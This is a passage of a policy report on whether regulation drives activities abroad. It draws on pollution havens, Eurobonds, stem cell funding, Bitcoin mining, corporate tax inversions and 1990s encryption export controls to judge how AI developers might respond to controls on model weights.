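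Most of the cross-border estimates that Dechezleprêtre and Sato collect are modest. In their own study of 42 countries and 62 manufacturing sectors between 1996 and 2011, a 10% increase in the energy price gap between two trading partners raised imports by 0.2%. Keller and Levinson found that when an American state's relative cost of pollution control rose by 10%, foreign investment fell by 0.79% in its manufacturing sector and by 1.98% in its chemical industry. Hanna found that American multinationals in counties that came under stricter air-quality rules increased their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%. A study of British firms found no sign that high compliance costs made companies more likely to set up foreign subsidiaries.

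Effects over short distances can be much larger. Within New York State, strict air-quality rules cut the number of plants relocating into a county by nearly 63% compared with less regulated counties, while a comparison across American states found no systematic effect on where new plants went. Dechezleprêtre and Sato suggest that neighbouring counties differ less in the other things a factory needs, so regulation has more influence on the choice between them. By the same reasoning, a rule in California should push an AI company to Nevada more easily than to France.

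Plants already operating under the strict air rules mostly stayed. Kahn found that they were less likely to close than plants elsewhere, but that those that stayed open grew more slowly. This may be because the rules were toughest on new plants and so protected existing ones from competition.

Early studies often compared places at a single date and found that regulation had little effect on where firms located. Such comparisons can mislead. A region with a deep port, cheap power and a skilled workforce may attract so many factories that the air gets worse and the government tightens its rules. The region then has both heavy industry and strict regulation, even if the rules have kept some factories away. Governments may also exempt the export industries they most fear losing, which hides the effect in figures for a whole sector. Researchers can reduce the problem by following the same firms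 or industries before and after a rule changes, which controls for advantages that stay the same. In a 2004 review, Brunnermeier and Levinson found that studies of this kind tended to detect significant pollution-haven effects where single-date comparisons had not. Counts of AI companies could mislead in the same way. The concentration of developers in San Francisco is evidence that the city is attractive, but not of how much Californian law burdens them.

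Averages across all industries also understate the effect on "footloose" industries, those whose plants are cheap to move. Even the dirtiest industries had little incentive to move. American paper, steel and oil-refining companies spent about 1% of their turnover on environmental compliance in 2005. Few owners would abandon a steelworks to save that much, but a ban on publishing weights could eliminate most of an open-weight developer's business. The pollution studies are therefore a fair guide to how developers would respond to reporting duties and audits, but a poor guide to their response to a ban.

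### A bond market and a data law

One financial market did move abroad and stay there. In July 1963 President Kennedy proposed the Interest Equalization Tax on Americans who bought foreign securities from foreigners, to slow the flow of dollars out of the country. The tax in effect added about one percentage point a year to what foreigners paid to borrow in New York. Foreign governments and companies turned to London, where banks sold dollar bonds, known as Eurobonds, to investors outside the United States. The tax ended in 1974, but the market did not return to New York.

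The tax was not the only cause. A $15 million issue for the Italian motorway company Autostrade, usually counted as the first Eurobond, preceded Kennedy's announcement of the tax by about two weeks. Later American limits on lending abroad also helped London, and it is impossible to observe how New York would have fared without the tax.

American banks did not have to emigrate either. They opened or enlarged branches in London and arranged the bonds from there. A bond issue needs a bank, some lawyers and buyers with dollars, so borrowers could move the transaction abroad without moving anything else. The closest equivalent for an AI developer is a single publication of weights by a foreign partner. The case also suggests that if a rule unintentionally drives an activity abroad, repealing the rule may not bring it back.

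The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, had a different result. Jia, Jin and Wagman found that venture investment in European technology firms then fell relative to investment in American ones, in both money raised and number of deals. Janssen and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They estimated that the law led about a third of the apps to leave the store and halved the rate at which new ones appeared.

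Neither study shows companies moving. The data law covers foreign firms that serve people in Europe, so a developer gained little by moving its office to New York if it kept its European users. It could comply, withdraw the app or never launch it. Investors had more freedom because they could choose an American company for their next investment.

Rules can also attract investors, as Abiri argued from Britain's regulatory sandbox, a supervised testing scheme. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) cites a positive correlation between the introduction of sandboxes and venture investment in financial technology, but notes that there is little empirical research on whether sandboxes work. The correlation could also arise because countries that expect an investment boom are more inclined to open sandboxes.

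### Stem cell research after 2001

In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal money for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still study new lines with private or state money if they kept that work separate from their federally funded work. Opponents feared that American research would fall behind.

*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) counted the later papers that cited 16 founding papers in the field, separating those by US-based researchers from the rest. For comparison, it did the same for founding papers on RNA interference, another 1998 discovery, which the policy did not affect. Relative to foreign research, and after adjusting for the trend in the comparison field, American follow-on work was 59% lower in 2002–03 and 29% lower in 2004–07. By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically distinguishable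 from zero.

Scientists with money or foreign contacts coped best, and got round much of the restriction without leaving their jobs. Output at the top 25 American universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while other American institutions recovered only in part. Harvard, for example, opened a stem cell institute in 2004 that had received about $50 million from donors by 2006. The number of papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell in 2001 but not afterwards.

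Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) doubt that there was any significant overall decline. They counted 1,847 papers on embryonic stem cells and found that American authors wrote 34% of them, the same as their share of papers on RNA interference. The two results conflict less than they seem to. Only 42 of those papers appeared in the field's first five years, so an early slump would hardly show in the total to 2010.

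Countries that restricted embryonic stem cell research itself, by law or through strong cultural norms, produced only 11% of the world's papers on embryonic stem cells from 1999 to 2010, compared with 28% of other stem cell papers. This group includes Germany, Italy and France. American researchers wrote embryonic stem cell papers with colleagues in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with colleagues in restrictive ones, compared with 1.5 times in the other two fields. These restrictions seem to have shifted the work far more than the American funding limit did, though some of the difference may come from a lack of interest in the restrictive countries.

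Stem cell research can shift between countries without anyone emigrating, since a biologist in Munich could switch to adult or animal cells while a laboratory in Singapore expanded. A survey by Levine, quoted in California Stem Cell Report (2006), found that American stem cell scientists were more likely than other biomedical scientists to have received a job offer in the previous year, especially from abroad. Levine's *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* describes relatively high mobility among stem cell scientists in restrictive states and a strong preference for permissive states. But job offers don't always lead to moves, and the addresses on scientists' papers show at most a brief rise in departures from the United States around 2003, too small to distinguish from chance.

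Stem cell scientists could also move within the country. In 2004 California's voters approved about $3 billion for stem cell research, so a scientist in a restrictive state could move to San Diego instead of Singapore. AI developers could not escape a federal ban on publishing weights by moving to another state, because a state can replace federal funding but cannot permit what federal law forbids.

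### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

Bitcoin miners earn new coins by running specialised computers that compete to add entries to the currency's shared ledger. China, then a major centre of mining, banned it in June 2021. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), the network's total computing power fell to about 57 exahashes (quintillion guesses) per second on 27 June. It reached 194 in December, close to its level before the ban, and a record 248 the following February. The United States' share of the total rose from about 11% in January 2021 to 38% a year later.

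These figures show how fast computing hardware can cross borders when its owners have a reason to move it. Miners were also installing new machines, so the figures do not show that every lost machine reappeared abroad. The American share of mining had roughly doubled in the first half of 2021, and Cambridge Judge Business School reported that China's had been falling for some time before the crackdown.

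Many miners also stayed and broke the law. China's reported share of mining power dropped to zero in July and August, then jumped to 22% in September and stood at 21% in January 2022. Miners could hardly have built so many hidden sites in a month, so the Cambridge researchers think it more likely that many had never stopped, and had used foreign proxy servers to hide their location until they felt safe. The estimates are rough because they rely on data from a few mining pools (groups of miners who share their earnings), which covered about 32% to 38% of the world's mining power, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance.

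A haven can lose its appeal quickly, as Kazakhstan did for Bitcoin miners. It had 18% of the world's Bitcoin mining in August 2021, soon after the Chinese ban. Power cuts and a week-long internet shutdown then forced miners to suspend work, and the government raised their taxes and began to pursue unregistered operations. By January 2022, Kazakhstan's share was 13%. A frontier AI developer would need a steady supply of power for years, and would have more to lose than a miner if the host government changed its policy.

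Bitcoin mining is close to the best case for regulatory flight, yet a large part of it stayed in China illegally. A miner earns the same coins wherever the machine runs and needs no local customers. The Chinese government also made no known effort to keep the machines in the country, whereas the United States already controls exports of advanced AI chips.

### What AI companies threatened and what they did

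In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in London that the company would stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the EU's draft AI Act. Because OpenAI was an American company, this was a threat to withdraw a product rather than to relocate. Two days later Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The company had been lobbying European officials for lighter treatment of its models, and in September it announced an office in Dublin.

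OpenAI said California's SB 1047 would drive engineers out of the state. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so that prediction was never tested. He signed a lighter safety law a year later, and the leading developers based in California stayed.

In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if opposition there blocked the company's plan to restructure as a more conventional business. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave. The state's attorney general let the restructuring proceed in October and announced that the company had committed to remain in California. The dispute was about control of a charity's assets, and the move under discussion would have kept OpenAI under the same federal law.

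In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the European Union because of regulatory uncertainty there. It followed through that September, when it released open-weight models under a licence that denied people and companies based in the EU the rights to the multimodal versions. Meta published the weights elsewhere and did not relocate any operations.

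No leading American developer is publicly known to have moved abroad because of regulation since then, even after the June 2026 directive. The best-known AI company to have moved is Manus, which went from China to Singapore. But the absence of moves is weaker evidence of bluffing than it looks, because SB 1047 did not become law and OpenAI got its restructuring, so the companies had no reason to carry out their threats.

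A company can also stay in the market and change its product or its corporate structure until the rule no longer applies. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, describe how this might happen under the EU's AI Act. A company might add a human who nominally approves each output, then argue that the system no longer meets the law's definition of AI. When the EU regulated genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create similar plants that fell outside the legal definition. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance with the AI Act could add as much as 17% to the development cost of affected systems, which would make avoiding it worth the legal fees. They concede that there is little documentation of companies doing this yet, because the law is new.

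### Which developers are likely to move

The activities that moved most readily had mobile assets, faced much higher costs in the strict jurisdiction than elsewhere, and did not need the home market. The table scores a bitcoin miner in 2021 and two kinds of American AI developer on these features. A high score means the feature favours leaving. The scores are judgements based on the cases above.

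| Feature | Bitcoin miner in China | Frontier developer | Small open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile assets | High: the machines need only power and a connection | Low: weights are easy to copy, but chips and staff are hard to move | High: a small team can rent computing abroad |
| Large cost gap | High: the ban covered the whole business | Low for audits, moderate for a publication ban, high for a lasting order restricting access | High for a publication ban, low for most other rules |
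| No need of the home market | High: the network pays the same everywhere | Low: it depends on American customers and investors | Moderate: users can download from anywhere, but funders may be American |

A frontier developer scores high on only one feature, and only under the most severe control. Even then, moving would close the gap only if a foreign company could escape the order.

A small developer looks much more like the miner. It may have no hosted service to fall back on, and its founders could start again in Paris or Toronto without moving a data centre. However, it would still need someone to pay for a training run at the restricted level.

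Having a ready destination also mattered in every case. London already had bankers and dollar deposits in 1963, and American states had cheap electricity and room for bitcoin mining machines in 2021. An American AI developer would be leaving the country that took in the miners, so it would need a destination elsewhere.

### Data that would settle the question for AI

No one has studied AI developers the way economists have studied factories. Such a study would need to record, for each significant model, where the developer was incorporated, where the main researchers lived, where the model was trained and who first published the weights. With several years of records from both before and after a new rule, researchers could compare developers that the rule covered with similar ones that it did not.

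A threshold in training computation would help, because models just above and just below it should be alike in most other ways. If developers began to train more models just under the threshold, they would be avoiding the rule without moving. The Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations might have allowed this comparison if the government had enforced it. Researchers could also compare states with different laws, but this would measure moves within the United States and, judging by the pollution studies, would overstate how readily companies would go abroad.

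Even the short-lived June directive may have changed plans. Leases on foreign data centres, options to buy power abroad and job advertisements for foreign offices would show whether Anthropic hedged more than its rivals in the following year. Companies that decided not to come to the United States are the hardest to observe. A count of departures would miss a founder who chose London over San Francisco because of the directive, so researchers would also need to track where new developers start and where their founders worked before.

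## Moving the legal headquarters and the record of corporate tax inversions

If a control on model weights applied only to companies incorporated in the United States, a developer could escape it with little more than paperwork. Since 1983, dozens of American companies have tried to lower their taxes in a similar way. In these transactions, which tax lawyers call inversions, they made a foreign company the parent of the group, while their managers mostly stayed where they were. Congress and the Treasury spent more than a decade trying to stop inversions, and their efforts show how far a government can go in disregarding a company's registered address.

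### How an inversion works

In the simplest form of tax inversion, an American manufacturer with factories in Ohio and Spain sets up a company in Bermuda. The manufacturer's shareholders swap their shares for shares in the Bermuda company, which then owns the manufacturer. The same people own the group as before, and both factories keep operating.

The swap saved money because American law based a group's tax residence on where its parent company was incorporated. Until 2018 a group with an American parent owed US tax on its worldwide profits, at up to 35%, although it could usually delay the tax on foreign profits until it brought the money home. A group with a foreign parent generally owed US tax only on what it earned in the United States. A foreign parent could also lend money to its American subsidiary, which then deducted the interest from its taxable profits. The Congressional Budget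 Office's *An Analysis of Corporate Inversions* (2017) gives the example of a company that saves $10 million by moving $50 million of profit from the United States to a country with a 15% tax rate.

Companies that inverted between 1994 and 2014 cut their tax from an average of 29% of earnings the year before to 18% the year after. Those averages cover only the 26 companies that had usable figures and made a profit in both years, and seven of them had a higher tax expense than the Congressional Budget Office would have expected without the inversion. Shareholders also usually owed capital gains tax on the share swap, and the company risked losing government contracts.

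The first known inversion was by McDermott International, an engineering and construction company that moved its tax residence from Texas to Panama in 1983 and kept its headquarters in Houston. The companies that chose Bermuda and the Cayman Islands around 2000 also typically kept their headquarters in the United States, and they did not systematically move capital or jobs abroad, according to *Corporate Expatriation, Inversions, and Mergers*, a report for Congress (Marples and Gravelle, 2021).

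### The 2004 rule

In 2004 Congress limited the tax effect of registering a company abroad when its owners stayed the same. Under section 7874 of the Internal Revenue Code, *Rules relating to expatriated entities and their foreign parents*, the tax treatment depends on how much of the new foreign parent the old American company's shareholders own because of their previous shares.

- At 80% or more, the United States taxes the new parent as an American company, so the inversion achieves nothing.
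- From 60% up to 80%, the parent counts as foreign but the group loses some of the benefit. For about ten years, it cannot use past losses or foreign tax credits to reduce the tax on gains from transferring its assets abroad.
- Below 60%, section 7874 does not apply.

A company can avoid the ownership test if it has substantial business activities in its new home country. Congress did not define "substantial". The Treasury once accepted 10% of the group's activity, and three companies, the insurance firm Aon and the oil drillers Ensco and Rowan, used this exception to move to Britain. In 2012 the Treasury raised the threshold to 25%, which the group must now meet separately for employees (by both headcount and pay), tangible assets and income. Marples and Gravelle think this effectively closed the route, although the cash machine operator Cardtronics announced a plan to use it in 2016.

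The remaining option was to merge with a real foreign company. In 2012, the American manufacturer Eaton bought Cooper, a smaller company incorporated in Ireland. Eaton expected its shareholders to hold 73% of the new Irish parent and its chief executive to run the combined company.

### A developer worth $1.3 trillion

The ownership test is much harder for a very large company to pass. Suppose a developer worth $1.3 trillion merges with a foreign company worth F billion dollars, and shareholders of both receive shares in a new foreign parent in proportion to the value of their company. The developer's shareholders then own 1,300 ÷ (1,300 + F) of the new parent.

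The partner must be worth more than $325 billion to bring that share below 80%, and more than about $867 billion to bring it below 60%. The developer would have to merge with one of the most valuable companies outside the United States and give its shareholders at least a fifth of the combined business. A start-up worth $1 billion would need a partner worth only a little over $250 million to get below 80%.

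Paying for the partner partly in cash would not help the developer avoid section 7874, because the partner's shareholders would receive fewer shares and the developer's own shareholders would keep a larger percentage. Listing the new parent on a stock exchange as part of the same deal would not help either, because section 7874 ignores shares sold in a related public offering. A developer with most of its staff, equipment and income in the United States would also fail the 25% tests.

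### The Treasury's rules and Pfizer's merger

In the first nine months of 2014, ten companies announced that they were considering inversions. Their combined assets, about $300 billion, exceeded those of all 48 companies that had completed inversions in the previous two decades. The drug company Pfizer, which planned to merge with its British rival AstraZeneca, accounted for more than half of the total. That plan failed because the two sides could not agree.

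That September the Treasury announced rules against several ways of getting below 80%. If cash and other passive assets made up more than half of a foreign partner's value, the Treasury would disregard them, because they made the partner look larger than it was. It would also disregard unusually large dividends that an American company paid before a merger to make itself smaller. If a company spun off a division to a newly created foreign company, the Treasury would treat the new company as American. A second set of rules, in November 2015, made it harder to merge with a foreign partner and then put the parent in a third country with lower taxes.

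Pfizer tried again that month with Allergan, a drug company based in Ireland. According to WNYC's *Allergan, Pfizer Call off Proposed $160B Merger* (2016), the deal would have moved Pfizer's address to Ireland but not its operations or headquarters. Pfizer's shareholders would have owned 56% of the combined company, under the 60% threshold. But Allergan was large partly because it had absorbed several American companies, including one that had inverted in 2013.

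On 4 April 2016 the Treasury issued a rule against this kind of serial inversion. Under the rule, the ownership test excluded a foreign company's shares to the extent that their value came from American companies it had acquired in the previous three years. Marples and Gravelle cite a calculation by the campaign group Americans for Tax Fairness that the rule would have raised Pfizer's share from 56% to roughly 70%. The companies called off the merger on 6 April. Pfizer (2016) said that the Treasury's action had driven the decision and that it had agreed to pay Allergan $150 million for its expenses.

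The same rule could apply to the developer in the earlier example. With a partner worth $400 billion, the developer's shareholders would own about 76% of the new parent, and the parent would count as foreign. But if half of the partner's value came from American companies it had bought with its own shares in the past three years, only $200 billion would count toward the test. The developer's shareholders would then be treated as owning 87%, and the new parent would be taxed as American.

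The Treasury could do this without a new law because section 7874 lets it write regulations "to treat stock as not stock". A company planning an inversion therefore faced the risk that the rules would change after it signed a merger and before the deal closed.

### How many companies inverted

The Congressional Budget Office counted 60 completed inversions from 1983 to 2015: one in 1983, 48 between 1994 and 2013, four in 2014 and seven in 2015. The table shows the office's counts beside each change in the rules. The last entry comes from *Recalling Inversions*, published in July 2021 by the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank.

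| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Section 7874 (2004) | Six inversions in 1999 and three in 2001 | A brief stop, then a return from 2005, with seven in 2012 |
| Treasury notice (September 2014) | Ten proposed in nine months, of which four went ahead | At least 14 more proposed by January 2017, of which 11 had gone ahead by the end of 2016 |
| Treasury rules (April 2016) | Seven completed in 2015 | At least six completed in 2016, counting the months before the rules |
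| Tax law (December 2017) | Few large deals in 2017 | No major inversion reported by July 2021 |

The 2004 law stopped simple inversions to Bermuda, but companies then turned to mergers. The 2014 notice had a similar effect on a smaller scale. Perversely, three of the six companies that dropped their 2014 plans sold themselves to foreign companies instead. The Budget Office notes that a foreign takeover is more likely than an inversion to move real economic activity out of the United States.

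People still disagree about what ended the wave of inversions. American Action Forum credits the 2017 law, which cut the corporate tax rate from 35% to 21%. The law also added penalties. A company that inverted within the next ten years would have to pay the old 35% rate, instead of 8% or 15.5%, on foreign profits it had built up before the law. Marples and Gravelle see signs that the Treasury's 2016 rules had already discouraged most tax-motivated inversions. Purchases of American businesses from Ireland, a favourite destination for inversions, fell from $176 billion in 2015 to $35 billion in 2016 and $7 billion in 2017, before the lower rate took effect. The timing favours the Treasury's rules as the explanation, though not decisively, because some companies may have been waiting for tax reform. Pfizer's chief executive said in 2017 that big deals were generally on hold until Congress settled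 it.

The lower rate probably helped keep companies from looking for other ways to leave the United States. The accounting firm PwC found in *Tax Notes* (2020) that American companies spent 50% more a year on foreign acquisitions in 2018 and 2019 than in the two years before the law. PwC took this as a sign that the United States had become a more attractive tax home. Wamhoff (2019), in *Legislation to Block Corporate Inversions Is Still Needed*, doubted that the problem had gone away. By 2026 the law firm Skadden was advising on moves into the United States, and its *Coming to America* (2026) reports that recent tax changes have led multinational groups to reconsider the case for an American parent company.

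Corporate tax inversions were never common, even in the pharmaceutical industry, which used them most. Nine of its companies had completed one by the end of 2015, and in 2011 those nine held about 3% of the industry's assets.

### From tax to model weights

Section 7874 is a tax rule and would not by itself extend a weight control to a foreign company, but Congress could use it as a template for a rule that would. Tax inversions worked for about twenty years because the tax code relied so heavily on where the parent company was incorporated, and a weight control need not depend on that at all.

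An export licence requirement applies to the file, regardless of who owns it. Congress could also apply a control to any company whose executives run it from the United States, or to any model that engineers in the United States helped to train. Several bills introduced in 2021, along with President Biden's budget for 2022, proposed a similar rule for taxes. They would have taxed a merged company as American if the American company's shareholders kept more than half of it or if its managers ran it from the United States. Under that test, the $1.3 trillion developer would have to merge with a company at least as large as itself, and its executives would have to leave the United States.

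Other rules already depend on more than a company's registered address. American chip rules use an ultimate-parent test, based on where the company at the top of a group has its headquarters, and reincorporating in Singapore did not put Manus beyond the reach of the Chinese government.

If a control covered only companies incorporated in the United States, the government could close the gap later, as it did for taxes. The Treasury's treatment of spun-off divisions would be a natural precedent for dealing with a developer that transferred its open-weight work to a new foreign affiliate.

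The tax comparison understates the harm of delay in controlling model weights. Congress enacted section 7874 in 2004, 21 years after the first inversion, and the Treasury was still closing gaps in 2016. The delay was tolerable because a company owes tax every year, so a late rule still collects most of the money. Congress even applied the law retroactively, to deals completed after March 2003. A late rule on weights could not undo a publication, so a government would have to get the scope of the control right at the start.

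The incentives also differ. Inverting companies sought a tax saving that averaged about 11% of their earnings, and they could stay profitable without it. A small open-weight developer facing a ban on publication would probably try harder to relocate.

### Langdock's move to Germany

In September 2026 Langdock, a Berlin company that sells businesses access to language models from many developers, announced that it was moving its legal headquarters from the United States to Germany. It is converting its American parent into a Societas Europaea, a form of public company under EU law. Euronews' *Why this fast-growing German AI start-up is moving its parent company* (2026) calls the move "highly unusual" and puts its cost in the millions. That is a large expense for a company with annual recurring revenue of over €40 million.

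Langdock had an American parent because of how it raised money. Y Combinator, an American start-up incubator, backed it in 2023 and, according to the Süddeutsche Zeitung's *KI-Start-up in Berlin*, sets up all its companies this way to make things easy for investors. German start-ups often add an American parent for similar reasons. Orrick's *U.S. Listings For German Scale-ups* (2026) calls this a "Delaware flip" and says it is common in early funding rounds.

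The arrangement became awkward because the company had promised its customers European independence. In June an Austrian student found the American parent in the company register, and criticism followed. A news agency report in the Rhein-Zeitung's *Gegen den Trend* (2026) gives legal risk as one reason for the move. Business customers increasingly worried about the Cloud Act and the Patriot Act, American laws that let the authorities obtain customer data under certain conditions. Codesphere, a software company from Karlsruhe, has made the same change with advice from the law firm YPOG.

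Langdock's case shows that a company will pay to change its legal nationality when customers care about it. But Langdock was moving towards its home market. It was already selling through a Berlin subsidiary, and its 65 employees in Germany did not have to move. An American frontier developer that registered in Berlin would be moving away from its home market, and its staff, chips and most important customers would still be under American law.

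The move also does little to protect Langdock from American controls on the models it sells. Another Commerce Department order like the June directive would bind the model's American developer, and Langdock's customers would lose access no matter where Langdock's parent was registered.

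## Developing software abroad under the US cryptography controls of the 1990s

Unlike Langdock, which changed its legal nationality without moving its staff, several American software companies in the 1990s stayed American while programmers in other countries wrote the strong encryption that the companies could not export from the United States. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. An encryption program, like a set of model weights, is a file that anyone can copy, so these cases are the closest precedent for a developer that keeps its offices in San Francisco and has a model trained or published elsewhere.

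### The controls

After the Second World War, the United States classed all encryption as a munition. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) describes the licensing process. To export encryption, a company needed a State Department licence that named the product and the actual customer. Approval could take weeks or months, and the department could refuse even if the customer could easily buy the same thing elsewhere. Diffie and Landau both worked at Sun Microsystems, a computer maker that wanted looser rules, so they were judging a policy in which their employer had an interest.

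The strength of an encryption system depends largely on the length of its key, measured in bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. Under a 1992 deal, the government gave quick approval to certain products with keys of up to 40 bits. Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer of the time could break such a key in about a month. A 56-bit key takes about 65,000 times as long to break. By the late 1990s, customers wanted 128 bits.

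No law restricted the use of strong encryption inside the United States, but the export rules made it scarcer there too. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and did not want to pay to build a separate version for the home market.

In December 1996 the Commerce Department took over most of the controls. *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), a rule from the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS), required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. For two years, companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop systems that would let officials with legal authority read the encrypted data. President Clinton had barred exporters from arguing that foreign companies already sold equivalent products.

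The 1996 rule kept encryption software under control even after its author had made it public. The United States thus removed, for encryption software, the exclusion that now lets developers publish model weights without a licence. The rule exempted source code (the version of a program that people write and read) if it was printed on paper, but the agency reserved the right to control printed code that a scanner could read.

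The same rule also barred US persons from giving foreigners technical assistance, including training, with the intent of helping them develop or manufacture controlled encryption, unless the government authorised it. *Restrictions on technical assistance by U.S. persons with respect to encryption items*, the text of this provision, covered the foreign branches of American companies as well as anyone in the United States. A company could not lawfully send its engineers to London to teach a British team. It was less clear whether the company could pay the British team for work the team already knew how to do. *New crypto regs outlaw financing non-US development* (1996), written by an activist, said the rule prohibited this too, but the Commerce Department later approved such an arrangement.

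The US government removed the provision on technical assistance in 2008. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption Simplification* (2008) explains that the ordinary controls on exporting technology already covered such assistance.

### PGP and the printed source code

Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program for encrypting email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated for over a year, and the case ended without charges or an explanation.

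MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could read easily. In *new source of PGP sourcecode*, Hortmann (1995) described turning the book back into software at the University of Bremen. The book's foreword warned that the State Department had not cleared it for export, but international booksellers seemed to ignore the warning.

Activists repeated the exercise on a larger scale for PGP 5.0 in 1997. According to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*, they bought the source code in 12 printed volumes totalling 6,000 pages, took the books to Norway and scanned them. By August the code was on a University of Oslo website. Cipher's *PGP 5.0 Source Code Exported* (1997) said it was unclear whether any American court had approved the method. The 1996 rule did, however, exempt printed code.

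Americans had written the program at home in this case, and only its publication moved abroad. A developer could not export model weights as printed text in the same way. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fill about 670 million pages at two characters per byte and 3,000 characters per page, or more than a million volumes the size of PGP's. The same file fits on a portable drive, but the exemption for printed code did not cover disks.

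### C2Net and Sun

C2Net, a small Californian company, sold Stronghold, a secure version of the Apache web server. Its encryption came from SSLeay, a free program by Brisbane programmers Eric Young and Tim Hudson. UK Web, a firm in Leeds, rebuilt the product for foreign customers. In September 1996 the two companies announced that they would sell Stronghold worldwide with full-strength encryption, while the export versions of Netscape's and Microsoft's servers had deliberately weak encryption.

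Sameer Parekh, C2Net's president, told Linux Gazette that the American office mostly handled marketing and sales. He said it also wrote the documentation but did little testing, because that was "too close to the export issue". The company still worked this way five months after the technical-assistance rule took effect. In *Re: SAFE Bill is a Disaster*, Parekh (1997) said that all development and all sales to foreign customers took place outside the United States. He accepted that he would have to renounce his US citizenship to operate from Anguilla. Moving the company there would not have freed him from rules that applied to Americans everywhere. No enforcement action against C2Net is publicly known.

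Sun tried something similar and had much more trouble. In May 1997 it announced that it would sell 128-bit encryption software from Elvis+, a company near Moscow founded by former Soviet space scientists. Sun owned 10% of Elvis+, which had based the software on SKIP, a protocol that Sun had developed and published. Foreign distributors would supply customers abroad, so nothing would leave the United States. Sun also said it had given Elvis+ no technical assistance. *Sun Sells Encryption Software Overseas, Skirting U.S. Policy* (1997) called this crucial, because such help would have brought the Russian software under American controls.

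The White House immediately said it was reviewing the arrangement. Mondaq's *Sun's Delivery Of Russian Crypto Is Delayed*, a note by lawyers, reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, asked Sun and Elvis+ for the product's source code. A March 1998 Wall Street Journal article, reposted in EKR's *Sun to hold Elvis+ export* (1998), reported that a Commerce Department inquiry had lasted nine months without a result. Sun had held back the product, although its lawyers had advised that it needed no permission. A Sun vice-president said the company, a major supplier to the US government, felt obliged to be a "good citizen".

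The government thus stopped the sale without having to show that Sun had broken any rule. It had less control over the individuals involved. The Sun executive behind the plan resigned to start an internet security company in Europe with the founder of Elvis+. The company was to employ much of the Russian development team.

### RSA and OpenBSD

In January 1999 RSA Data Security, a leading American maker of encryption software, opened a subsidiary in Brisbane built around Young and Hudson, who had written SSLeay. *RSA's Australian deal* (Bellovin, 1999) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the Commerce Department had approved the plan beforehand, on condition that no American technology or staff went into the product. American Banker's *Australia deal sets stage for RSA encryption parley* describes the product as RSA's first to be available outside the United States with keys of any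 length. RSA's president, Jim Bidzos, told Tech Monitor that producing software offshore was the only way to compete in world markets with rivals such as Baltimore, based in Ireland and Britain.

RSA moved very little to Australia. It hired two people who already lived there and bought a program they had already written. The approval suggests that the activist of 1996 read the technical-assistance rule too strictly, since the department let an American company pay for encryption work abroad as long as foreigners supplied the expertise.

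Davidson reported that Queensland's premier opened the Brisbane centre, but RSA could not depend entirely on Australia. McLellan (1999), in *Re: Australian Crypto?*, quoted a newspaper report that Australian officials had told a local firm they would refuse an export permit for its 448-bit product. In December 1998, the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement, had decided to lift controls on mass-market encryption only up to 64 bits. Each country applied the agreement differently, so RSA's plan depended on Australian officials continuing to allow exports.

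OpenBSD, a free operating system, needed no US approval to distribute its encryption code. Theo de Raadt ran the project from Calgary, and programmers outside the United States wrote the code. An American could send encryption software to Canada without a licence, but normally needed one if the software was to be sent on to other countries. The project could therefore distribute its encryption code freely only because the code was written outside the United States and Canada allowed free software to be exported.

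### How much encryption foreigners could supply

Researchers at George Washington University and Network Associates, an American security company, tried to count the encryption products made outside the United States. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) updated a database that dated back to 1993. The researchers posted a call for information to newsgroups and mailing lists, and searched trade magazines, buyers' guides and the web. In three weeks they found 149 products missing from the December 1997 edition, which brought the total to 805 products from 35 countries. At least 167 of these used algorithms stronger than the 56-bit standard.

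The survey shows that buyers could find strong encryption abroad, but not how many of them did. It counted products rather than sales, and it counted obscure programs the same as widely used ones. The researchers judged foreign products to be about as good as American ones on average, based on products that Network Associates had bought or downloaded over the years. Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned against the controls, partly funded the researchers.

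Hoffman and colleagues also describe a 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, which found that American software still dominated world markets. However, American companies could still lose whole lines of business because of the controls. Brokat, a German firm, offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in exported American browsers. A committee advising the US government reported in 1998 that Brokat had won half of Europe's internet banking market, although encryption accounted for at most 10% of its revenue.

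According to the survey, the technology was not "slipping away from the United States", because other countries already had the expertise. RSA, Sun and PGP's company had bought some of that expertise and left it in those countries.

The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, had recommended in 1996 that the government relax its controls progressively but not abolish them. Congress had asked for the study, and 13 of the 16 experts on the panel had security clearances. The panel concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm, and that companies should be able to export 56-bit products easily. Diffie and Landau note that many opponents of the controls had expected a panel with so many former officials to support the government. The report had no immediate effect.

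### Why the government gave way

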